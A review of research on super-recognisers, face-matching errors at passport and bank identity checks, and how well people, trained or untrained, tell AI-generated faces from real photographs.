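The first scientific account of super-recognisers described four people who came forward because they thought they were exceptionally good with faces. According to Lander and colleagues, all four did better than any of 25 ordinary people at learning new faces and at recognising celebrities from pictures taken before they were famous.

Many researchers now define a super-recogniser as someone who scores at least two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2% of people. The usual test is the long version of the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people learn six faces and then pick them out from sets of three. This test is not well suited to choosing passport officers, who have both faces in view and don't need to remember either. The definition also varies. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, criticise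 one well-known study for accepting people who had scored above average on any of several tests.

Still, the ability does carry over to matching. Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025) measured perception, memory and matching separately and found that super-recognisers did better than other people at all three (*Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures*). In the studies that Ramon and colleagues reviewed in 2019, the advantage was between 5 and 17 percentage points, depending on the test. This is useful, but far less than some publicity suggests. No research supports one agency's claim that super-recognisers remember 80% of the faces they see and ordinary people only 20%.

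The most detailed public account of how to find super-recognisers comes from the New South Wales Police. The force invited about 17,000 staff to take three online tests, and 1,670 completed all of them. Dunn and colleagues then applied two standards. Fifty-four people met the weaker standard, which required an average across the tests at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm for the general public. Only 15 met the stricter standard, which required that level on every test. The researchers invited both groups to their laboratory for further tests, and 38 people came, including 11 of the 15.

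In one of these tests, people compared a selfie with a passport photograph, as a bank might when someone opens an account online. The super-recognisers did considerably better than students but were still wrong about 20% of the time. Even the best of them were wrong 8% of the time, according to UNSW's *How psychologists helped NSW Police find super-recognisers in its ranks*. The test was harder than most real checks, because the photographs were often taken years apart and the researchers had used software to find strangers who looked alike. However, a determined impostor would also look for a close likeness.

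Where super-recognisers look on a face seems to partly explain their ability. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (Dunn, Varela and colleagues, 2025) used eye-tracking data from 37 super-recognisers and 68 typical viewers, who had each studied new faces for five seconds at a time. In some rounds, they could see the face only through a small window that followed their gaze and showed as little as 12% of it.

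The researchers reconstructed what each viewer's eyes had taken in, with sharp detail near the points where the viewer looked and blur further away. Nine neural networks trained to recognise faces then had to match each reconstruction to a full photograph. The networks were more accurate with reconstructions from typical viewers' gaze than with randomly chosen parts of the face, and most accurate with those from super-recognisers' gaze.

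Super-recognisers look at more of the face, so their reconstructions contained more information. Their advantage remained after the researchers allowed for this extra information, but it was small, with an odds ratio of 1.04 (1 would mean no difference). The viewers were also memorising faces rather than comparing them, so where people look is probably only a small part of the explanation.

James Dunn, the lead author, told Gilbert in *The science behind people who never forget a face* that the skill behind these eye movements "isn't something you can learn like a trick". The most revealing part may differ from face to face, and super-recognisers seem to find it automatically. Training novices to look at ears and facial marks can still help them a little, but a fixed rule like this doesn't teach them to find what is distinctive about each new face.

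### Selecting instead of training

If most courses don't work and natural ability varies so much, an agency might do better to choose staff who are already good at matching faces. The case for this is quite strong, because face recognition ability is stable over time, partly inherited and quick to test online. Selected officers are also fast. The police super-recognisers were more accurate than facial examiners with a two-second limit, and about as accurate with 30 seconds. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* adds that ability varies so widely that any large organisation probably already employs people who are very good at this.

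There is now some evidence that the advantage extends to real police material. In 2021, the Berlin Police invited all of its nearly 18,000 officers to be tested. Ramon and Vowels analysed results from the 270 who completed three laboratory tests and five tests based on images from actual cases. The wrong answers in the police tests were faces that software had mistaken for the target. The 68 officers who met a laboratory definition of super-recogniser did better as a group on all five police tests. The difference was modest on some tests and large on the hardest one.

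The laboratory tests also missed some officers who did very well with the police material. Ramon and Vowels trained a program to tell from the five police scores whether an officer was a super-recogniser. Its accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that agencies should test people on the tasks they will do. This is sensible advice, although Ramon is not a neutral judge of the police tests, since she helped to develop them and advises the Berlin Police. The volunteers were also unusually good, since a quarter of them qualified as super-recognisers.

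Selection is less reliable for individuals than for groups. Of the 38 people who came to the laboratory in New South Wales, 12 fell below the original standard on both memory and matching. Some of this is to be expected, because some of the top scorers out of 1,670 people will have been lucky the first time. Nearly all of the 38 still beat the average student, and the group chosen by a stricter standard maintained its performance better. Dunn and colleagues therefore recommend requiring high scores on several tests and then retesting.

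High scorers may also be overconfident. Dunn and colleagues report that, in other studies, super-recognisers made more errors with high confidence than facial examiners did. A confident mistake is harder to correct because the officer has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

The benefit of selecting staff by test also depends on how many applicants an agency can turn away. Ramon and colleagues simulated an ideal recruitment process for a job in which unselected staff are right 75% of the time. They assumed a correlation of 0.5 between recruitment test scores and job performance, which is about the highest that existing studies support. The first two rows of the table show their results, and the other two are rough calculations from the same assumptions.

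| Who works at the desks | Share of candidates | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only those more than two standard deviations above average | 2% | 12 points |
| Only those more than one standard deviation above average | 16% | 8 points |
| The better half | 50% | about 4 points |
| Everyone except the weakest sixth | 84% | about 1.5 points |

Selection brings large gains only if it rejects nearly everyone. If 100 people apply to be passport officers, two or three will meet the strictest standard. An agency with 500 officers would have about 11 who met it. If each worked 40 hours a week, two or three of them would be on duty at any time, which is too few to run the passport desks at a large airport. Moving the weakest officers to other duties is much easier but hardly changes the average. By these figures, a few minutes' training on ears and facial marks would help about as much as replacing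 the weaker half of the staff, if the effect of the training lasted and carried over to real work.

Selecting checkers for natural ability is more practical where the agency can send them the pictures. A bank that compares selfies with licences can send doubtful cases to a few specialists anywhere in the country, and a passport office can do the same with applications. At an airport, super-recognisers could handle second inspections, where their speed would help, but they would see only the travellers whom the first officer had stopped.

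An agency can use both selection and training. The fingerprint research suggests that talented people can improve further, and Ramon and colleagues note that combining several people's judgements adds to the gain from selection, as pairing skilled people with software may do. Tests on the job are still missing. The researchers in New South Wales did not track the selected officers' performance at work or test them on live photo-ID checks, and Ramon and Vowels say that the Berlin officers' performance on duty still needs study.

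## Fatigue, hurry and the rarity of impostors

An officer who scores well on a 40-pair test may do worse on a night shift with a queue at the desk. The officer may have been comparing faces for hours, have only a few seconds for each traveller, have slept badly, or have gone so long without meeting an impostor that another one seems unlikely. These pressures need different remedies. If officers have become biased towards answering "same person", a supervisor could in principle correct this by getting them to act on weaker doubts. If they have become less able to tell faces apart, the same advice would restore their detection of impostors only by making them refuse more genuine travellers than before.

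### A thousand faces in a row

Most laboratory tests of face matching take only minutes. In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) had students at the University of Kent judge 1,000 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches. The students began with just over 80% right on both kinds of pair. Their accuracy on match pairs then rose slowly, but their accuracy on mismatch pairs fell throughout the session, until they were accepting about half of them as matches.

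The UK Border Force had suggested two remedies, rest breaks and moving between desks. In one experiment, 25 students took a five-minute break after every 200 pairs, and in the other, 25 students moved to a new booth at the same interval. Neither remedy stopped the decline. The students who took breaks did no better than a control group without them, even though by the end they were working so fast that they got a minute of rest for every two minutes of work. Those who changed booths were slightly more inclined to say "same person" just after a move than just before it.

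The decline came mostly from a shift in bias. In the experiment with breaks, sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.89 around the first break to 1.58 around the last, and the students also became more inclined to say "same person". By a rough calculation from these figures, the shift in bias accounts for about three-fifths of the lost accuracy on mismatches, and the loss of sensitivity for the rest. In the experiment with changes of booth, accuracy on mismatches fell from 72% around the first move to 64% around the last, with no significant change in sensitivity. Each experiment had only 25 students, so the difference between their sensitivity results may be due to chance.

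It is hard to say how much of this would happen at a passport desk. The participants were students with nothing at stake, and they made their 1,000 decisions in roughly an hour, without the conversations and paperwork that interrupt an officer's comparisons. They also saw each of 200 pairs five times, and seeing two faces together repeatedly may make them seem to belong together. A drift towards answering "same person" makes people wrong more often when half the pairs are mismatches, but it would make an officer right more often, because nearly every traveller is genuine. The officer would therefore have even less reason to notice the drift.

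Tiredness probably does not fully explain the decline. Accuracy began to fall within a few minutes, after the first 40 pairs, and rest did not restore it. Alenezi and colleagues conclude that mental fatigue alone cannot explain this, although they acknowledge that larger samples might show some benefit from breaks. If the decline starts this early, shortening an officer's turn at the desk from two hours to one would not prevent it.

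### A few seconds per traveller

The students in the long task chose to speed up, but passport officers often have to. When *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* appeared in 2017, UK officers had a target of getting 95% of European passengers through within 25 minutes of joining the queue. The study imitated this pressure in two experiments, with 80 and 60 students. Each student compared 200 portraits with student-card photographs taken at least three months earlier. About 8% of the pairs were mismatches, and no face appeared twice. A gauge showed whether the student was keeping up with a target that varied between 2 and 10 seconds per pair, and a row of figures showed how many people were still in the queue. Students could spend longer on a difficult pair and make up the time later, as an officer can.

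Hurry lowered sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell matches from mismatches. In the first experiment, d′ was lower with time targets of 4 and 2 seconds than with 10, and in the second it was lower with 4 seconds than with 6. The tighter target in the second experiment also made students more inclined to say "same person". They detected 11 percentage points fewer mismatches with a 4-second target than with an 8-second one, while their accuracy on matches hardly changed. Overall, hurry reduced accuracy by a modest 5 to 7 percentage points.

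The passage of time did more damage. Between the first and last fifths of the first experiment, accuracy on mismatches fell from 74% to 53%, while accuracy on matches rose from 66% to 81%. Sensitivity did not change significantly, so this was a shift in bias towards answering "match". The result also shows that the drift in the 1,000-pair experiments did not depend on repeating the faces.

These students knew that most pairs would match, which might have encouraged them to say "same person". But *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) found the same drift when half the pairs were mismatches. Over the session, the time target fell from 10 seconds to 2 for 20 students and rose from 2 seconds to 10 for another 20. By the last block, both groups leaned towards "same person", although the first group's target was then at its shortest and the second's at its longest.

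Four seconds is not a safe minimum for a passport desk. Bindemann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with limits of 6 and 15 seconds, in which time pressure mattered only when people also had to check details such as age, height and postcode. Officers have to check such details as well as the face, so they probably need longer than four seconds. More time helps only if people use it, and the students in the 2017 experiments took about 3 seconds per pair even when the target allowed 8.

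People look for longer when they have to rate particular features before deciding whether two faces match. Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, asked some participants to rate how alike the eyebrows, noses and mouths were in each pair. This improved sensitivity in an experiment with 769 people, but not significantly in another with 841. It also raised the average time per pair from about 14 seconds to 36. A bank clerk reviewing a doubtful application could spare the extra time more easily than an officer with a full arrivals hall.

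### Poor sleep

Shift work often disrupts sleep. In *Perceptual impairment in face identification with poor sleep* (2016), Beattie, Walsh and colleagues gave the short Glasgow test to 102 visitors at a science centre, then asked how they had been sleeping. The 25 whose answers suggested insomnia were somewhat less accurate than the other 77, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. They accepted more of the mismatches but did about as well on matches. In a second experiment, 50 people kept sleep diaries for three nights before the test. The 25 short sleepers, who averaged just over five hours a night, made more errors than the 25 who averaged eight hours. This time most of the extra errors were on matches.

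Fysh and Bindemann list sleep loss among the conditions that selectively impair accuracy on mismatches. That fits the results for the visitors with insomnia but not for the short sleepers. Beattie and colleagues do not report sensitivity (d′), but in both experiments the poor sleepers did worse on one kind of pair without doing better on the other. A shift in bias alone would have improved their accuracy on the other kind, so poor sleep probably goes with lower sensitivity. If so, telling tired officers to be more suspicious would mostly delay more genuine travellers, and better rosters would be more sensible.

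However, the experiments do not prove that lack of sleep causes the errors, because the researchers did not keep anyone awake, and anxiety or low mood could affect both sleep and face matching. Whatever the cause, it is worrying that poor sleepers were as confident as everyone else, and that those with insomnia were more confident than the others when they were wrong.

### When almost nobody is an impostor

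Papesh and Goldinger (2014) tested whether people miss more impostors when impostors are rare. They showed people a face beside an ID card and varied how often the two belonged to different people. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people missed 25% of mismatches when these made up half the pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and had already found it in other searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage.

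People may miss rare impostors for two main reasons: they stop looking too soon, or they look just as carefully but want stronger evidence before they say "different". In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that misses fell when people could correct their responses, so hasty answers seem to explain many of the misses in searches for objects. Papesh and Goldinger also let people reconsider, but with faces it made little difference. This suggests that rarity changes people's threshold for saying "different", and therefore their bias.

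Such a change is reasonable if the aim is to minimize errors. When nine cards in ten are genuine, a slight difference between face and photograph is more likely to come from an old picture than from an impostor. But the resulting threshold does not suit a border agency that considers a missed impostor worse than a short delay.

Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, tested the effect of rare mismatches on 259 students in three experiments. In the first, both photographs in a match pair were taken on the same day. Rarity made the students more inclined to say "same person" but did not change d′, their ability to tell matches from mismatches. In the other two, the photographs in a match pair were taken at least six months or a year apart, and mismatches made up only a tenth of the pairs in the rarest condition. In these experiments, rarity lowered d′.

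Some of the loss in sensitivity may come from the calculation. A perfect score makes d′ infinite, so Weatherford and colleagues replaced perfect scores with lower ones, using a formula that depends on the number of pairs. As printed, the formula gives 80% to a student who caught all ten rare mismatches, but 96% to one who caught all 50 in the balanced version. This makes sensitivity look lower when one kind of pair is rare. In a separate analysis based on their confidence ratings, the students were also worse at telling the pairs apart when mismatches were rare, so the loss is probably not all an artefact.

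Professionals missed rare mismatches in much the same way as everyone else in the two larger experiments in *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021). These professionals were recruited online and said they checked IDs at work. They included bar staff, security guards, police and border officers. The two experiments had 704 and 1,462 participants, who compared a passport photograph with a video of someone turning their head. In the smaller of the two, rarity affected bias (how readily participants called a pair a match) far more than sensitivity (how well they told matches from mismatches).

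### Why some experiments find no effect

Other experiments have found that people catch rare mismatches just as well as common ones. Weatherford and colleagues (2020) describe one from 2010 in which people judged 49 pairs containing either 24 mismatches or none, and then a final pair that was always a mismatch. People who had seen no mismatches were no more likely to miss it than those who had seen 24. Weatherford and colleagues object that the final pair looked much more alike than the earlier mismatches, so the group that had seen obvious mismatches was poorly prepared for a subtle one. This is a fair criticism, since that group's errors were the baseline.

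The experiments by Davis and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because they were large and used varied photographs. In the first, participants weren't told how common mismatches would be. Super-recognisers did equally well whatever the mix, while people of ordinary ability caught a larger share of mismatches when these were rare, the reverse of the usual effect. In the second, people with above-average ability were told in advance which kind of pair would be in the majority. They caught 85% of mismatches when these made up a tenth of the pairs and 86% when they made up half. Davis and colleagues say that this experiment showed the expected effect, but they base that on other comparisons, such as the 89% caught when mismatches were in the majority. A border agency needs to know whether its staff will miss more impostors when impostors become rare, and in this experiment rarity made a difference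 of only one percentage point.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) also found that making mismatches rare had no significant effect on accuracy among 78 people who saw a machine's verdict on each pair. The evidence is weak, because the blocks with rare mismatches contained only two or four of them. Participants did become more inclined to say "same person" when mismatches were rare.

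| Experiment | Share of mismatches | Feedback during the task | Detection of rare mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papesh and Goldinger | 10% or 50% | After errors | Misses about doubled |
| Weatherford and colleagues, varied photos | 10%, 50% or 90% | After errors or every answer | Worse |
| Weatherford and colleagues, varied photos | 10%, 50% or 90% | None | No significant change |
| Davis and colleagues, participants not told the mix | 10%, 50% or 90% | None | Better for ordinary participants, unchanged for super-recognisers |
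| Davis and colleagues, participants told the mix | 10%, 50% or 90% | None | About the same as at 50% |
| Kokje and colleagues | 5%, 10% or 50% | None | No significant change |

The table suggests that feedback explains much of the disagreement, as Kokje and colleagues propose. Someone who is told of every error soon learns that saying "different" is usually a mistake. But the 2020 experiments tested only about nine students without feedback on each mix of pairs, too few to rule out an effect of rarity. In the last of those experiments, rarity shifted bias even without feedback.

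Knowing the mix of matches and mismatches in advance is a less convincing explanation. Davis and colleagues thought their first experiment produced the reverse result because nobody had warned the participants. However, *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* reports an experiment in which awareness of the mix reduced the low-prevalence effect. Its meta-analysis of earlier studies also found no significant effect of the share of mismatches on accuracy.

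To settle the dispute, researchers would have to show every group the same critical mismatches and vary feedback and advance warning separately. They would need many participants, because each would see only a few mismatches. They should also test mismatch rates well below 10%, since Weatherford and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of the IDs people present are fake. There is good evidence that people can become more willing to say "same person" when mismatches are rare, especially when they get feedback, but not that rarity always doubles the number of impostors they miss.

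If the miss rate did double, the officers in the earlier example would miss 28 of the 100 impostors among 100,000 travellers, not 14. If the only cause was a shift in their bias, they would also refuse about 2% of genuine travellers instead of 6%, so about 4,000 fewer people would face a second inspection. An agency that saw fewer genuine travellers at second inspection, with no change in procedure, would have some reason to suspect a shift in bias.

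### Rotation, feedback and test impostors

Moving officers from one desk to another seems unlikely to help, since changing booths did not help the students in Kent, and passport desks, like those booths, look much alike. Rotating officers between different kinds of work, such as comparing faces and inspecting documents, might help more, but the Kent experiments did not test this.

Feedback has mixed effects on face matching. Weatherford and colleagues cite two studies in which it improved accuracy, but in their own experiments it made the low-prevalence effect worse. In a more elaborate version, professionals looked at each pair again after answering and considered its similarities or differences. When mismatches were rare, bar staff who did this performed worse than people with no professional experience. Feedback may therefore be more useful in training that includes many mismatches than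 during a shift in which almost every traveller is genuine.

It might also help to tell officers whether they lean towards answering "same person" or "different people". Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, in *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, report that people who lean towards "same person" on one matching test tend to do so on another (a correlation of 0.59). They also cite evidence that people who are worse at matching shift their threshold for a match further when mismatches are rare. An agency could measure both tendencies before assigning officers to desks, though nobody has shown that this would reduce errors at work.

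Supervisors could make impostors seem less rare by sending people to the desk with somebody else's passport, or by slipping mismatched pairs into a queue of online applications. But raising the share of impostors from one in 1,000 to one in ten would take 11,000 test cases for every 100,000 real travellers, and people in the 2014 experiment still missed nearly half of the mismatches at that rate. Matching the even mix of a laboratory test would take almost as many test impostors as real travellers. Short bursts of frequent mismatches would need fewer test cases, but Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson list them among the remedies that failed to remove the bias in earlier experiments.

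Test impostors are more useful for measuring errors than for preventing them. An agency cannot count the real impostors its officers miss, but it knows how many test impostors it sent. If officers missed 14% of 200 test cases, the agency would know their miss rate for such cases to within about five percentage points. It would also need to record how many genuine travellers they refused over the same period, because officers who hear that a test is under way may catch more impostors by stopping more people.

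## Telling a generated face from a photograph

The officers at the Sydney Passport Office compared applicants with real photographs. A bank clerk who reviews an online application also has to judge whether the picture is a real photograph, because the applicant may have sent an AI-generated image.

Being good at matching faces does not necessarily help someone spot a generated one. If a fraudster steals a driving licence and uses AI to generate a convincing selfie of its owner, the selfie will match the licence photo, so a clerk who is excellent at comparing faces is more likely to accept it than a clerk who is bad at it.

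A generated picture of a real person helps a fraudster impersonate that person, for example to take over their bank account. A generated picture of an invented person can instead support a false identity, such as a customer or job applicant who has never existed.

A false identity usually needs more than one picture, because the checker will compare a selfie with the photo on a licence. Generators can produce several images of one invented face, and people seem to compare these much as they compare photographs. In *Synthetic and natural face identity processing share common mechanisms*, Uittenhove, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested 90 people on pictures of 21 real women and 21 invented ones. Participants saw two pictures, one after the other, for half a second each and said whether both showed the same woman. For both real and invented women, participants did worse when two different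 faces were more similar, and those who scored well on separate tests of ability with faces did better.

Participants were less accurate with the invented women, getting 78% of match pairs and 82% of mismatch pairs right, compared with 93% and 89% for the real women. This doesn't tell us much, because the match pairs were not equally hard. For the real women they were edited copies of a single photograph, while for the invented women they were separately generated images. A clerk who compares a forged licence with a generated selfie will therefore probably judge the pair on likeness, as if the person existed. The fraudster has to choose the pictures with some care, since Uittenhove and colleagues discarded a very large proportion of their invented faces for looking abnormal.

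### Faces that look more real than photographs

In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people 128 faces, some real and some made by the face generator StyleGAN2, and asked which were real. People were right 48.2% of the time, no better than guessing (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026, *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*). Another 223 people rated the generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones.

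StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces images of faces and the other classifies images as real or generated. As they train, the first network's faces become harder to tell from photographs.

In 2023, Miller and colleagues found that people judged some generated faces to be human more often than they did real faces. They called this AI hyperrealism. The effect was strongest for white faces, probably because most of the photographs in StyleGAN2's training data were of white people.

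The effect was larger with the generator's successor, StyleGAN3. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 664 people. In one experiment, people saw a single face for up to ten seconds and decided whether it was real. The main comparison group, 61 ordinary people with no training, caught 31% of the fakes, while the 63 super-recognisers caught 41%.

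The ordinary participants caught 31% of the fakes partly because they were inclined to say "real". But their sensitivity (d′) was also below zero, at −0.49, which means they called real photographs fake more often than they called fakes fake. A rough calculation from their average d′ and bias suggests that they called about 45% of the real photographs fake. They would have done better by reversing every answer. Guessing would have given a d′ of about zero, which is what the untrained super-recognisers had. The ordinary participants must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

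The leading explanation for why generated faces pass as real is that they are unusually average. Psychologists often describe faces as points in a "face-space", in which each dimension is a way that faces vary, such as the width of the nose. The average face is at the centre and distinctive ones are further out. Most people's noses are close to average width, so the photographs a generator learns from contain many such noses and few extreme ones, and the faces it produces end up near the centre. According to Miller and colleagues, viewers find these faces familiar and take the familiarity as a sign that the face is real.

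James Dunn and colleagues in Australia tested part of this explanation with neural networks that recognise faces. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the networks placed generated faces closer to the centre of face-space than real ones. The researchers also showed 200 faces, half of them generated, to 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated people of lesser ability. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the others 50.7%. Super-recognisers tended to call a face artificial if it was near the centre. The others relied more on age and often wrongly assumed that older-looking faces were real.

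Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers made them considerably more accurate, but pooling those of eight ordinary people made no difference. Pooling cancels out mistakes that vary from person to person, so it helps if each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The ordinary participants were barely more accurate than chance, so their answers contained almost no useful information for pooling to recover.

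A bank that already employs super-recognisers to compare faces would therefore gain something by also asking them whether the faces are real, particularly in groups. But their 57% score on this task is far below their score at matching faces. Dunn also told Dolan that some of the best people at spotting generated faces were not super-recognisers, so an employer who wants this ability would have to test for it directly.

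Averageness doesn't explain every result. Sulimani and colleagues showed 54 people real and generated faces, then tested their memory of them. People recognised 72.9% of the generated faces and 66.6% of the real ones, the opposite of what we would expect if generated faces were less memorable. They also classified about 65% of each correctly, with no sign of hyperrealism. All the faces were white, in greyscale, and cropped to remove the hair. Averageness could still explain why people did worst on the memory test when they chose between two generated faces, since average faces would resemble one another.

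### How much depends on the pictures

Many newer image tools use diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a study in which Alexis McGuire and colleagues showed 169 people 96 faces, each of which was real, made by a GAN or made by a diffusion model. People were right 58.4% of the time. The diffusion faces were no harder to spot than the GAN faces, and people rated them as less realistic.

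Other participants, however, trusted the diffusion faces most. On a scale from one to seven, these faces averaged 4.70 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.36 for the GAN faces and 4.03 for the real ones. McGuire suggests that people judge realism and trustworthiness through different psychological mechanisms. Anyone whose job includes forming an impression of an applicant could favour a forgery because the person looks honest.

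In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found somewhat higher accuracy with diffusion faces from the Lancaster study. Their 172 participants, all aged 30 or under, looked at a few labelled examples, then saw each face for 2.75 seconds and were right 65.5% of the time.

Scores in other experiments range from below chance to fairly good. All the rows in the table refer to people without substantial training.

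| Experiment | Where the generated faces came from | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues, first experiment | ChatGPT with DALL·E, edited to match real photos | 43% |
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | 48.2% |
| Dunn and colleagues, ordinary participants | StyleGAN2 | 50.7% |
| Pavão | Midjourney, difficult cases only | 54% |
| McGuire and colleagues | A GAN and a diffusion model | 58.4% |
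| Sulimani and colleagues | The website Generated Photos, cropped | 65% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 65.5% |
| Online test with 50,444 people | Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly | 76% of fakes, 74% of real photos |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85.2% |

The first and last rows are particularly hard to reconcile because both experiments used ChatGPT. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave the chatbot 96 real photographs and asked it to generate an image of a fictional person in the style of each one. Their 110 participants were right 43% of the time. The researchers estimated that people correctly identified 62% of the real photographs and 20% of the fakes.

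In contrast, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that 1,664 people averaged 85.2%, and half of them scored 90% or more. Editing may partly explain the difference. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each generated image to match its real counterpart. These adjustments could remove the signs that Kim and Kim's participants often said they had looked for, such as odd texture or a painting-like appearance. Among participants using phones, those who looked for these signs were more accurate.

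The mix of pictures also made Kim and Kim's test easier. Generated faces made up two-thirds of their pool of 210, so someone who answered "AI" every time could expect to score about 67% rather than 50%. The 85% score is still well above that, which shows that people can spot many generated portraits taken straight from a popular tool. Participants did slightly better on computers than on phones. Accuracy also fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade on phones and two on computers.

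At the other extreme, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult images for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. The 165 users averaged 54% and improved little when they retook the test. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes the table's much larger online test, which included full-figure and group pictures as well as portraits.

For an identity check, the results with carefully chosen pictures are more relevant than the overall range, because the clerk sees only the picture the forger chose. Someone who needs one convincing selfie can generate a hundred, throw away those with odd teeth or waxy skin, and blur the best one a little.

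### Generated pictures of real people

Unlike an invented face, a picture used for impersonation has to look like a particular person, so people who know that person might notice that something is off. Kramer and colleagues tested this with pictures of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. ChatGPT refused requests for named celebrities, so the researchers uploaded a photograph of each without a name and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. It sometimes refused these requests too, apparently because it recognised the face, and the researchers then picked another celebrity.

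In this experiment, 115 people saw a single picture with the celebrity's name and decided whether it was real. They were right 52% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. They correctly identified an estimated 70% of real photographs and 32% of fakes.

Knowing the celebrity mainly helped people accept real photographs. Kramer and colleagues estimate that people who were extremely unfamiliar with a celebrity accepted 59% of the real photographs, while those who were extremely familiar accepted 79%. The share of fakes that people caught fell slightly with familiarity, from 34% to 29%. This makes sense if knowing a face means knowing how much it can vary, as Jenkins and colleagues argue. Someone who has seen an actor tired, made up and badly lit will accept an unusual picture of that actor, including one generated by DALL·E.

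A checker can also compare the doubtful picture with real photographs of the same person. In the next experiment, 127 people judged each picture while it was shown between two photographs of the same celebrity, both labelled as real. Overall accuracy rose to 58%. People caught about 56% of fakes, a large improvement, but accepted about 62% of the real photographs, somewhat fewer than before.

This is fairly close to the position of a bank that has reliable photographs of a customer on file and receives a new selfie, except that the bank clerk has usually never seen the customer before. Kramer and colleagues estimate that participants who were extremely unfamiliar with the celebrity correctly judged about 55% of fakes and 55% of real pictures when they had reference photographs. That is a d′ of only about 0.25, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out guessing. The reference photographs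 were rather more helpful to participants who already knew the face.

The reference photographs also need to be genuine. In the last experiment, 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures of a celebrity and had to find the generated one or say that all three were real. When one was generated, they picked it out only 33% of the time. A clerk who receives both a licence scan and a selfie from the same applicant may be comparing one generated picture with another. A photograph that the bank obtained earlier, or directly from the agency that issued the licence, avoids this problem.

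The celebrity results may overstate how good forgeries of ordinary people would be. Kramer and colleagues think a generator will probably produce a better likeness of someone whose face appeared often in its training data. A generated selfie of a private person might therefore look less like them. But a clerk who doesn't know the person will tolerate a fairly poor likeness, because real photographs of the same stranger often look quite different from one another too.

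### Can people be trained to spot fakes?

The claim that people can learn to tell generated faces from photographs is increasingly common, and the evidence for it has grown stronger since 2022. Whether that evidence is strong enough for a bank to rely on depends on which fakes people learned to spot, how long they remembered what they learned, and how many genuine pictures they began to doubt.

Early training mostly pointed out glitches. Nightingale and Farid showed people typical flaws and told them after each face whether they were right. Their accuracy was 59%, compared with 48.2% for people without training. Bray and colleagues (2023) tried three kinds of training, and accuracy was around 60% with each. The control group scored 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

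Gray and colleagues also trained people to spot glitches in generated faces. In about five minutes, participants looked at six flawed faces, including one with a tooth in the exact middle of its mouth, and practised on 20 others, with feedback during the session. Ordinary people then caught 51% of the fakes and super-recognisers caught 64%, compared with 31% and 41% in the untrained groups.

After training, ordinary people still could not tell generated faces from real ones. Their d′ rose only to about zero, which means they no longer mistook the fakes for the more real faces, but they called roughly half of all the faces fake. Super-recognisers did get better at telling the two apart, and their d′ rose to 0.74. By the same rough calculation as before, they doubted just over a third of real photographs, about the same share as super-recognisers without training. When other participants saw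 a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the fake, trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time and trained ordinary people 48%.

Glitches disappear as generators improve, so Amy Dawel, George and colleagues, in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, directed people's attention to overall impressions of the face instead. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) lists six: symmetry, proportionality, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* adds that they are less expressive, distinctive and memorable.

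BBC News Brasil's *Can you identify an AI-generated face?* (2026) reports that all 45 participants improved after training, with average accuracy rising from around 40% to 80%. A few scored almost perfectly. Taking the test twice did not explain the gain, and a team in Canada got similar results online. After training, participants were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which had not been true before.

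Such a large gain is less surprising if people start out below chance. Someone who already notices that a face is unusually regular, but takes this as a sign of a real person, only has to learn to draw the opposite conclusion, which is presumably much easier than learning to see a difference in the first place.

| Training | Generator | Result without training | Result with training |
|---|---|---|---|
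| Nightingale and Farid: glitches and feedback | StyleGAN2 | 48.2% correct | 59% correct |
| Bray and colleagues: examples or advice | StyleGAN2 | 51% correct | About 60% correct, not a significant gain |
| Gray and colleagues: glitches and feedback, ordinary people | StyleGAN3 | 31% of fakes caught | 51% of fakes caught |
| Dawel and colleagues: six overall impressions | StyleGAN | About 40% correct | About 80% correct |
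| Rehman and colleagues: face regions and glitches | StyleGAN2 | 24% of fakes caught | 63% of fakes caught |
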